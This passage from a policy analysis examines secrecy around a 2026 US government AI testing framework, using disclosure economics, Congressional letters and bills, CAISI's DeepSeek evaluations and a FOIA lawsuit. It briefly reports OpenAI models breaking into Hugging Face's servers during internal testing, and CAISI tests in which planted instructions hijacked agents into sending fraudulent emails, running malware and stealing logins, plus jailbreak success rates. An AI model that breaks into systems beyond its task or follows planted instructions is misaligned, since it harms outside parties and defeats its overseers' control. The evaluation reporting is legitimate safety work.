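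Other critics compared AI with industries that the government already regulates. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, pointed to drugs and cars, whose regulators publish criteria, take public comment and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, used banks as the comparison, because their outside auditors know what counts as a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The bank comparison supports publishing the rules more than the results, because American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

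In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagined officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He offered no evidence that anyone had done this, but he worried that officials could do it in secret.

Free-market critics care more about the power that unwritten or unseen standards give officials over companies. R Street's Adam Thierer expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Mitchell's *Trump Admin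 Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), which quotes Chilson, also reports the defence that the framework is still evolving. That defence is weak because agencies routinely publish unfinished documents for comment, as CAISI has done with its draft on measuring uplift.

### What the largest developers gain

The coalition warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could "unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to control the officials meant to regulate it. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations, according to Ashley Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

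Developers that have read the rules can build a 30-day review into their launch plans, while others must guess. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that haven't seen the rules might not volunteer for review at all. Those firms would then compete with products that had been through federal review, and Nolan found smaller labs worried that customers would prefer models they saw as "government-approved". Trusted partners may also gain, since they can work with a new model before their competitors know they have it.

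Staying outside the framework also has advantages. It reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so many smaller developers avoid a process that has already delayed the leaders. The export controls shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. Nolan noted that the exemption might help companies trying to catch up. But according to Mitchell, officials told the industry in August that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, which could subject small developers to rules they had never read.

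The charge of unfair advantage is therefore plausible but unproven. None of these critics named a customer who had changed supplier because of the review. Publishing the procedure would still be an easy remedy, because it would give every developer equal access to it without revealing any test results.

### How a claim escapes testing

In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the purpose of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If officials publish neither the criteria nor the results, he wrote, outsiders "will just have to take the White House’s and the companies’ words". He added that outsiders would be unable to rule out that officials had approved a model as a favour to a friend or blocked one because of a grudge.

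The June export controls left the public with two accounts and no way to tell which was right. Anthropic said it had tested its models with government officials and received assurances that they were safe. According to Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Two weeks later, OpenAI attributed the limited release of GPT-5.6 to the government: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". Customers could not tell from this whether officials had found a danger or were just being cautious.

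Companies also cite government testing as reassurance. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists developers' work with CAISI on pre-release evaluations among the existing building blocks of safety. Readers learn from this that the tests took place, but not how the models performed.

People can be misled even when nobody lies. Suppose the NSA gives an unreleased model ten hacking tests, and the model does startlingly well on two and badly on eight. An official who wants new powers tells a reporter about one of the two successes. The developer, which wants customers, publishes an in-house study in which its safeguards stopped most attacks, and adds that it cannot discuss government testing. When a senator's aide asks about the other tests, the official cites classification and the company's confidentiality, and the company refers her to the official.

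Protect Democracy contrasted the government's secrecy with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. Readers could compare these accounts, but they have no such material for a model that officials call dangerous based on the classified benchmark.

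### What a listener can learn from unverifiable talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the listener cannot verify it and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much such talk can convey. A well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action that affects them both. They found that the listener can learn more when the two have closer interests.

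In their standard example, restated in terms of danger, the danger from a model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the danger, while the speaker always wants a response 0.1 higher. The speaker cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the listener knows the speaker would be tempted to exaggerate. The most he can convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he wants a response at least 0.25 higher than the listener does, nothing he says carries any information, and a sensible listener ignores him.

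This result counts against the broadest version of the critics' argument, because an uncheckable warning can still be informative if the speaker wants roughly what the public wants. But the public can seldom measure how far the speaker's interests differ from its own. An official may gain authority when people are alarmed, or credit when they are calm. A developer may attract investors if its model seems powerful and customers if it seems safe. According to Protect Democracy, two of the leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it filed its complaint.

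### Why a ban on speaking makes silence uninformative

When speakers can prove what they say, a listener can also learn from their silence, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes this type of model as one in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (invented numbers), and each can publish its score at no cost. The developer with a 5 publishes. Buyers now know that the silent developers average 2.5, so the one with a 4 publishes to avoid being mistaken for a 2.5. The remaining three average 2, so the one with a 3 publishes as well, and then the one with a 2. Only the worst developer stays silent, so buyers can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

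The reasoning works only if buyers know that the silence is voluntary. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score from 1 to 5, and the law forbids one of each pair to publish. Free developers with a 3, 4 or 5 still publish. Those with a 1 or 2 do better by keeping quiet, because the silent group includes high scorers who are forbidden to publish, which raises its average to about 2.6. Buyers therefore treat a silent developer with a score of 1 as if it had scored about 2.6. If the law silences all ten, buyers can only assume the overall average of 3.

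Classification bars developers from disclosing results. The framework's nondisclosure terms may do the same, but outsiders do not know their wording or who has accepted them. At present, a developer can withhold an embarrassing in-house result and let people assume that the government requires its silence. Publishing the nondisclosure terms would help even if every score stayed secret, because readers would know when developers were required to stay silent.

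Unlike a company's cleared engineers, officials with the power to declassify can choose to release evidence for their claims. If they cite a secret score but refuse to release even a summary, listeners may reasonably treat the refusal as a reason to doubt the claim, though a weaker one while the model is unreleased.

Unravelling is often incomplete even when no law restricts disclosure. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why sellers fail to disclose voluntarily and whether the certifiers who test products for buyers report accurately. A legal duty of silence therefore removes a clue, the seller's choice not to disclose, that was already imperfect.

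### What secrecy does to a warning

In an example with invented numbers, an official or a company has 1,000 occasions to say that a new model calls for urgent action. The danger is real on 200 of them, so a listener should put its probability at 20% before anyone speaks. The speaker says "urgent" on 90% of those 200 occasions, which makes 180 true warnings.

If outsiders can check, speakers are careful and say "urgent" on only 10% of the 800 occasions without real danger, which makes 80 false alarms. Of the 260 warnings, 180 are true, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief that the danger is real from 20% to about 69%. If nobody can check and the false alarm rate rises to 60%, there are 480 false alarms. Then only 180 of 660 warnings are true, and hearing one should raise that belief only to about 27%.

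For any rate of false alarms *f*, the listener's belief after a warning is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8*f*). The table gives some values.

| Rate of false alarms | False alarms per 1,000 occasions | Belief after hearing "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 69% |
| 20% | 160 | 53% |
| 40% | 320 | 36% |
| 60% | 480 | 27% |
| 90% | 720 | 20% |

In the bottom row speakers say "urgent" just as often when there is no danger as when there is, and the listener learns nothing.

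Secrecy makes it easier to raise false alarms, because speakers who exaggerate are less likely to be exposed. It also makes true warnings less persuasive. Suppose legislators act only when they think a danger is more likely than not. With checking, each warning is 69% likely to be true, so they act on every one, responding to 180 real dangers and 80 false alarms. Without checking, false alarms rise to 480 and each warning is only 27% likely to be true, so they act on none and miss all 180 dangers. Legislators who don't notice that speakers have become less careful still believe each warning is 69% likely to be true, and so act on all 480 false alarms.

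This hurts an honest official as much as it hurts the public, because her warning sounds the same as everyone else's. Kartik's model suggests that telling the plain truth may not help her. Listeners who expect exaggeration discount every claim, so if a speaker reported the exact truth, they would believe something less. In his model, nearly everyone therefore exaggerates, and the less they stand to lose by lying, the more they exaggerate.

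The same arithmetic applies to unfounded reassurance. Suppose again that 200 occasions are dangerous and 800 are harmless, and that the speaker says "safe" on 90% of the harmless ones, or 720. With checking, he also says it on 10% of the dangerous ones, or 20, so a listener who hears "safe" can lower her estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 3%. Without checking, he says it on 60% of the dangerous ones, or 120, and her estimate falls only to about 14%. A dangerous model is then easier to pass off as safe, and the developer of a safe one struggles to prove it.

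This argument depends on the assumption that secrecy raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 60%, but nobody has measured the real rates. If other pressures on speakers kept the rate to 20%, a listener who heard a warning could still be 53% confident that it was true, so the warning would be fairly informative even without the evidence behind it.

### What still restrains a speaker in secret

Speakers may be careful if they expect someone to check later. Kartik gives the examples of taxpayers who face random audits and of stock analysts. Analysts tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm does business with the company they are rating, but they have less reason to do so the more their pay depends on accuracy.

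Reputation is a check on what a developer says about a model it will soon sell, because customers will discover within weeks whether the description was true. It is a weaker check on claims about a model the company keeps for internal use, and weakest for an official citing a classified score, which may stay secret long after he has left office. A false alarm may go undetected even in hindsight, because if officials delay a model and no attack follows, the public cannot tell whether they prevented a disaster or there was never any danger.

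A warning is more believable when the speaker loses something by giving it. An official who uses a secret finding to ask for a larger budget gives up nothing, while a company that holds back a product it could sell, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, gives up revenue. The publicity may offset some of that loss.

The risk of leaks also gives officials a reason not to exaggerate. Much of what the public knows about the framework, the halt to CAISI's reports and the NSA's attempt to slow work on encryption came from people who were not supposed to talk. But leakers choose what to disclose, and they have mostly described rules, meetings and quarrels. Someone who reads that a model did frightening things in a secret test still has to take the leaker's word for it.

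Rival agencies with access can examine the evidence itself. Officials disagreed over the summer about whether the NSA or CAISI should do the testing, and an agency that loses such an argument has a motive to find mistakes in the winner's work. Its staff may be unable to mention those mistakes outside a secure room, though. This check by rival agencies has probably weakened since the autumn, because the White House has drawn CAISI's staff closer and the SI Force now coordinates the agencies' AI policy.

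Rival companies have the engineers, the computing power and a commercial reason to expose a false claim. Before the June export controls, another company claimed that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, as Londoño noted, and the public learned of the claim from the press. But a company can also gain from a false alarm about a competitor, so its accusation needs checking too. Agreement between rivals is better evidence because each supports a competitor's account, as when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in encryption.

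But rival labs all benefit if investors believe AI is powerful, and they all need the goodwill of officials who can delay a release. Tech Policy Press judged that the labs had probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. Conner was certain that OpenAI had noted the government's treatment of Anthropic when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Companies are therefore more likely to contradict one another than to contradict the government, and they have the least reason to challenge an official whose exaggeration makes all their products sound more powerful.

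## The case for publishing findings and withholding only dangerous details

Officials could publish how they tested a model, what they concluded and how sure they were, while keeping the test items and working attacks secret. This would give outsiders something to check without giving attackers instructions. Senators from both parties asked for versions of this approach in the summer of 2026, and governments have handled other sensitive assessments this way.

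### Two letters from the Senate

Senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, soon after the press reported the halt to CAISI's publications. In the letter, which his office released, he welcomed the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal American AI technology or sabotage it with poisoned training data. But he thought publication also served the national interest, because CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models and open findings gave other researchers something to build on. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and keep publishing where possible. He didn't say what would make publication impossible, so officials could honour the request and still publish very little.

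On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials. They complained that the government had suspended Anthropic's models in June over an undisclosed concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). They asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the officials who apply them, and how a company could rebut a finding. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

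Senator Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He is one of the senators most likely to see secret evidence, yet he signed a request for a public answer. A secret answer would not have addressed the senators' main worry, that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when Washington might cut off an American one.

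None of the nine questions was a request for a test score. Full answers would have shown how officials judge models, but not whether Anthropic's model was dangerous. Budd came closer to requesting that evidence, since CAISI's research includes measurements, but he did not specifically ask for results from the classified benchmark.

### How to split a test report

A classified annex holds the secret part of a report in a separate document, while the main text, which carries the conclusions, is public. The Obama order on classification directs officials to use an annex whenever practicable if only a small portion of a document is classified. Congress often writes this arrangement into law when it requires a report from an agency. Outsiders then know that an annex exists, and readers with clearance can compare it with the main text.

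Suppose the NSA gives a new model 60 hacking tasks. In the public part of its report, the agency could describe the types of tasks, the computing budget, the scoring method and whether the developer had switched off the safeguards. It could add that the model solved 42 tasks and the best earlier model had solved 36. The classified annex would contain the tasks themselves, the flaws the model exploited, the tools connected to it and the transcripts.

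With only 60 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The new model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from about 57% to 80%, and the earlier model's from about 47% to 71%. Luck could easily explain the difference of six tasks. If an official told a reporter that the new model was a frightening leap, the reporter could check the published numbers and ask what justified that description.

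Margins of error don't cover everything that might be wrong with a test. American intelligence analysts therefore state separately how likely something is and how much confidence they have in the evidence. An AI tester might write that a model can probably break into a company's network, but that confidence is low because nobody was defending the simulated networks in the test. This would help a legislator judge how much to rely on the result while teaching an attacker almost nothing.

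Outsiders still could not confirm that the model had solved 42 tasks, but they could compare the figure with the developer's own results and run similar tests once the model was on sale. They could check little if an official said only that a secret result was alarming.

### Where governments have already done it

In January 2017 the American intelligence agencies published a declassified version of their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It gave the same conclusions as the classified version but left out much of the supporting evidence. It also disclosed that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump's chances, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

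Later reviewers could check those published confidence levels against the classified evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee did so and endorsed the assessment in 2020. A CIA review in 2025 concluded that the evidence had not justified high confidence in that one judgment. The dispute is still bitter, but both sides can point to the specific published sentence they disagree about.

Britain's treatment of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei is a closer parallel to AI testing. From 2010, security-cleared specialists at a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's equipment for flaws. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether it was operating independently of the company. From 2014, a board led by British officials oversaw the centre and published an annual report. In 2019 the board said it could offer only limited assurance that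 Britain could manage the long-term risks of using the equipment. It reported, for example, that one version of the software for mobile base stations contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. That was evidence of careless engineering, but publishing it gave attackers little help.

### What CAISI published about DeepSeek

CAISI has published this kind of report. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others private tests it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

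The security findings were starker. CAISI's testers planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) from what users had asked them to do. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement gave no margins of error for these figures.

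The report on a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026, a month before the executive order. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and withheld the questions for two of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software to another programming language (questions withheld) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
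| Abstract puzzles (questions withheld) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score, with 95% range | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the American models in science and mathematics but fell well behind on both tests with withheld questions. It may have learned some of the public material in training, but that can't fully explain the gap, because it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a platform developed by Arizona State University.

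The overall score comes from a method devised for school exams. It assigns each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek multiplies them by more than 12. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

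CAISI also published much of what a critic would need. It gave the computing budget for the longer tasks and noted that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other testers'. It disclosed that it had estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to show that it had set the model up properly.

The May report left out the questions for the two withheld tests, and fuller descriptions of its software test and statistics were promised for later. It also had no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or propaganda. Representative Khanna complained in the summer that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda, but those results were already missing in May, before the White House ordered the halt.

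In May CAISI published a table that included the hacking score of a named American model, GPT-5.5. In July its joint report with the British institute gave only averages for unnamed American models. GPT-5.5 was already on sale in May, so the table does not show that CAISI would have published scores for unreleased models, but it does make it harder to argue that publishing a named model's score is dangerous in itself.

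### How a summary can mislead

Critics of secrecy have good reason to distrust summaries, because their writers choose what to include. The DeepSeek V4 report shows how much that choice can matter even when every number is accurate. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it resembled one released eight months earlier. An official could cite the first comparison to alarm Congress about China or the second to reassure it.

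CAISI's defence was that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That is a good protection, and the NSA could adopt it without making any task public. Before each evaluation, the NSA could deposit a list of its tests with an inspector general, so that nobody could quietly drop those with unwelcome results.

A commitment of that kind doesn't control what politicians say about the results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The findings appeared alongside his remark, so readers could at least see that CAISI had tested only three models from one company. CAISI also seems to have been willing to publish results that didn't suit him. In May it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the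 previous year's finding on cost.

Readers cannot check an official summary against a document they are not allowed to see. The public 2002 white paper on Iraqi weapons left out doubts that were in the classified estimate. A summary of a secret AI test could just as easily change "may be able to" to "can".

Officials can also mislead by choosing which summaries to release. If they publish only when a model looks frightening, they can create a false overall impression even if every summary is accurate. A fixed rule would prevent this, such as one requiring a summary of every completed evaluation within 60 days of the model's release. Such a rule would not help with urgency claims about unreleased models, and officials often most want to make those claims before release.

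### What a bare conclusion gives away

Defenders of secrecy object that publishing a conclusion can help an adversary even if the details are withheld. They argue that spies could learn from it which company is worth stealing from or, as with the December warning about encryption, which weakness is worth looking for.

The government has accepted some of this risk before. When CAISI published the 94% figure and the hijacking result, it showed criminals which model would help them if they used a common jailbreak and whose agents were easy to subvert. It presumably judged that warning businesses choosing a model mattered more. Customers of American companies need the same kind of warning, though the government has less to lose from embarrassing a Chinese company than an American one.

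Officials can also replace a score with a broad category, saying that an unreleased model is weaker than the best model on sale, about equal to it, or clearly stronger. In the example of the 60 hacking tasks, the answer would be "about equal", which would be enough to rebut a claim of a sudden leap. Broad categories also make the secret threshold harder to work out. However, a developer or an official could describe a model near the top of a category as if it were near the bottom, and outsiders could not dispute it.

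A few findings can't be published safely even as a vague category. If a model discovers a way to break a system that everyone uses and nobody can quickly replace, disclosing this in any form may start a race to find the same method. Officials would have to delay publication, but they could still record when they made the finding, why they were withholding it and when they would reconsider, so that a later reader could judge whether they had acted in good faith.

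### Someone to compare the summary with the record

The best safeguard against slanted summaries is to have an independent person read both the summary and the full record. Judges already do something similar in American criminal trials, where prosecutors may replace a classified document with a summary only if the judge finds that the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. Under a similar standard for AI tests, the reviewer would decide whether the summary gives readers the same view of the danger as the full record would.

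Britain tried something close to this in 2016, when Parliament was debating whether to give the intelligence agencies powers to collect data in bulk. The government said the powers were vital but could not publish most of its evidence. David Anderson, a senior barrister who served as the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, led a small security-cleared team that examined about 60 case studies and questioned the agencies. He reported publicly that the agencies had proved their case for three of the powers, and that they had a distinct but not yet proven case for a fourth, hacking equipment on a large scale. Withholding full approval from one power made his approval of the others more credible.

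In the United States, inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are the obvious candidates to check classified claims about AI progress. Their staff can hold security clearances and are used to comparing official statements with internal files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, checked the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, against the bureau's records. He found 17 significant errors and omissions and published most of his report.

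But an inspector general works within the executive branch. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some audits on national security grounds, though the law requires notice to Congress. An inspector general who fears dismissal may certify a misleading summary, which would be worse than no certification.

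An outside auditor would be harder for a president to dismiss. But the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will work for the companies, and the published commitments do not give them access to the government's results. They could certify a developer's summary of its own tests but not the NSA's summary of its tests. An auditor of government tests would need security clearances and a contract that allowed it to publish an unfavourable opinion.

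Any certifier also needs technical help. A lawyer can confirm that a summary accurately reports 42 successes out of 60 but miss that half the tasks were badly designed. The five Democratic senators' question about independent experts is therefore more important than you would guess from its place in the middle of their list. If outside specialists had helped to build or review the benchmark, a certifier could comment on the quality of the test as well as the accuracy of the summary.

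### What the bills in Congress would disclose

So far the administration has decided for itself what to publish. Several House proposals would take some of those decisions away from it, mostly by requiring developers to report to the government.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Its sponsors revised it in November, so these July terms may have changed. Large frontier developers would appear in a public federal registry and would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the bill's four definitions of such an incident do not require harm to have occurred. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress,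 would report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the secretary was using the power. A developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such a challenge would test an urgency claim more severely than a published summary would, because the developer has the motive and expertise to attack weak evidence. The bill would make these orders the only federal means of restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid the hearing by using another power.

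Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so the balance between public and confidential reporting could change.

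A narrower bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Congress could then ask about incidents it might not otherwise have known about. The public would still depend on what the department or those members chose to disclose.

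These reporting duties cover incidents, emergency orders and the companies' own safety work, so they would not produce a public summary of a routine result on the classified benchmark. Congress could require such a summary by having the NSA write an unclassified report with a classified annex on each covered model after its release, and by naming someone outside the agency to certify that the report and annex agree. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

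## How much of the withheld material is classified, and what courts can do about it

Congress has not yet passed any of these bills, but FOIA already lets anyone request the government's records on AI testing and sue if an agency refuses. A lawsuit's prospects depend heavily on whether the records are classified, because judges question national security claims far less than other reasons for secrecy. In August 2026 the line between classified and unclassified records seemed clear, because Executive Order 14409 classified only the benchmarking process and a White House official had described the review framework as unclassified. By the end of October, the government was claiming a national security exemption for almost everything one group had requested.

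### A request that left out the secrets

That group, Protect Democracy, sent the same request to four offices on 7 August: Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered six categories of records. Three concerned the framework's full text, the companies that had joined it or that officials had considered, and its legal basis. The other three concerned the terms, companies and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to coordinate with industry on fixing software flaws.

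Protect Democracy deliberately did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. Its complaint described what it wanted as "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". This was a sensible tactic because it kept the dispute away from the subjects on which judges defer most. It also means that the group could win everything it asked for and still not obtain any test scores.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the resources to search faster, which is plausible given its backlog. For one quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2025) listed 280 backlogged requests and 33 processed ones. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about two years even if no new requests arrived. Other agencies are slow too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports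 that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Treasury and the export-control bureau did not respond to Protect Democracy's request for faster handling, and OSTP said the group had submitted its request through the wrong channel.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can issue before deciding the case. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that new models were going through the secret review all the time, so a victory many months later would come too late to inform anyone's decisions. Several outsiders, including the California state senator Josh Becker, provided supporting declarations.

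Within two weeks the group had 132 pages from OSTP. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found that officials had blanked out nearly all of them (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). He learned little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and by when, but leave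 it free to claim exemptions.

### What the government is holding back

ONCD sent the refusal on behalf of all four offices in a letter dated 30 October. The offices had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's account of the index.

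| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another statute), 5 (internal and privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

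The government therefore claims the national security exemption for 29 of the 30 records and 53 of the 60 pages. If those claims are correct, classification is the main barrier even to the records that seemed unclassified. But the count covers only the records in Protect Democracy's narrowed request. It excludes the benchmark, CAISI's unpublished evaluations and OSTP's 132 pages, so nobody outside the government can say what share of all the withheld material is classified.

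The index shows that officials were already approving trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record they offered on the legal authority for the two programmes is a draft of an order that Trump signed nine days later. If the four offices have a finished legal opinion, the index doesn't list it, nor does it list any record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

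### When did the framework become classified?

The October letter seems to conflict with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, Exemption 1 protects information only if officials have classified it in accordance with both the procedures and the standards of the executive order on classification, not merely if they could have.

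The official may have been speaking loosely, or the framework may mention the secret threshold in a sentence or two. In the second case, the exemption covers those sentences, and the government must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The letter says the government can separate nothing, which is a strong claim about seven pages that seem largely procedural.

Someone may also have classified the framework after August. The Obama order allows this even after a FOIA request has arrived, but only document by document and only if the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official is involved. Protect Democracy could therefore ask who classified the framework, when they did so, and whether the company staff who read it in early August had clearances.

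The emails raise the same problem, because officials sent them to AI companies. But officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. Revealing that one bank has early access to a model may be harmless, but a full list of banks with access could show a foreign intelligence service which banks lack it.

Even the level of secrecy is unclear. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage from the letter warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase does not match the wording for any of the three levels in the Obama order.

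### How a judge examines a secret

In 1974 Congress overrode President Ford's veto to give judges the power to read classified records in private and decide for themselves whether an agency may withhold them. The agency has to justify withholding the records, usually with a sworn declaration from an official explaining what harm their release would cause.

The D.C. Circuit (2025), which would hear any appeal in Protect Democracy's case, restated when an agency's declaration is enough to justify withholding information. The declaration must explain the withholding in reasonably specific detail, the information must logically fall within the exemption, and there must be no contrary evidence in the record or evidence of bad faith. In national security cases, judges also give "substantial weight" to an agency's prediction of harm because they doubt their own ability to predict it. They often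 accept a plausible declaration without reading the withheld document.

The August remark could count as contrary evidence, though not very strong. The speaker was unnamed, his words reached the public through a news story, and the government can file a declaration saying he was wrong.

Protect Democracy would have a better chance if it could persuade the judge to read the framework, because judges who read disputed documents sometimes find that an agency has described them wrongly. In 2021 Judge Amy Berman Jackson read a Justice Department memorandum about the Mueller investigation. The department had presented it as advice on whether to prosecute Trump, but she concluded that officials had never really been considering prosecution. She ordered the memorandum's release, and the D.C. Circuit upheld her decision in 2022. Judges don't always see every disputed document, however. In *Council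 on American-Islamic Relations*, a dispute over immigration vetting records, the government gave the judge a redacted copy of one report for private inspection but not three State Department documents that were also disputed.

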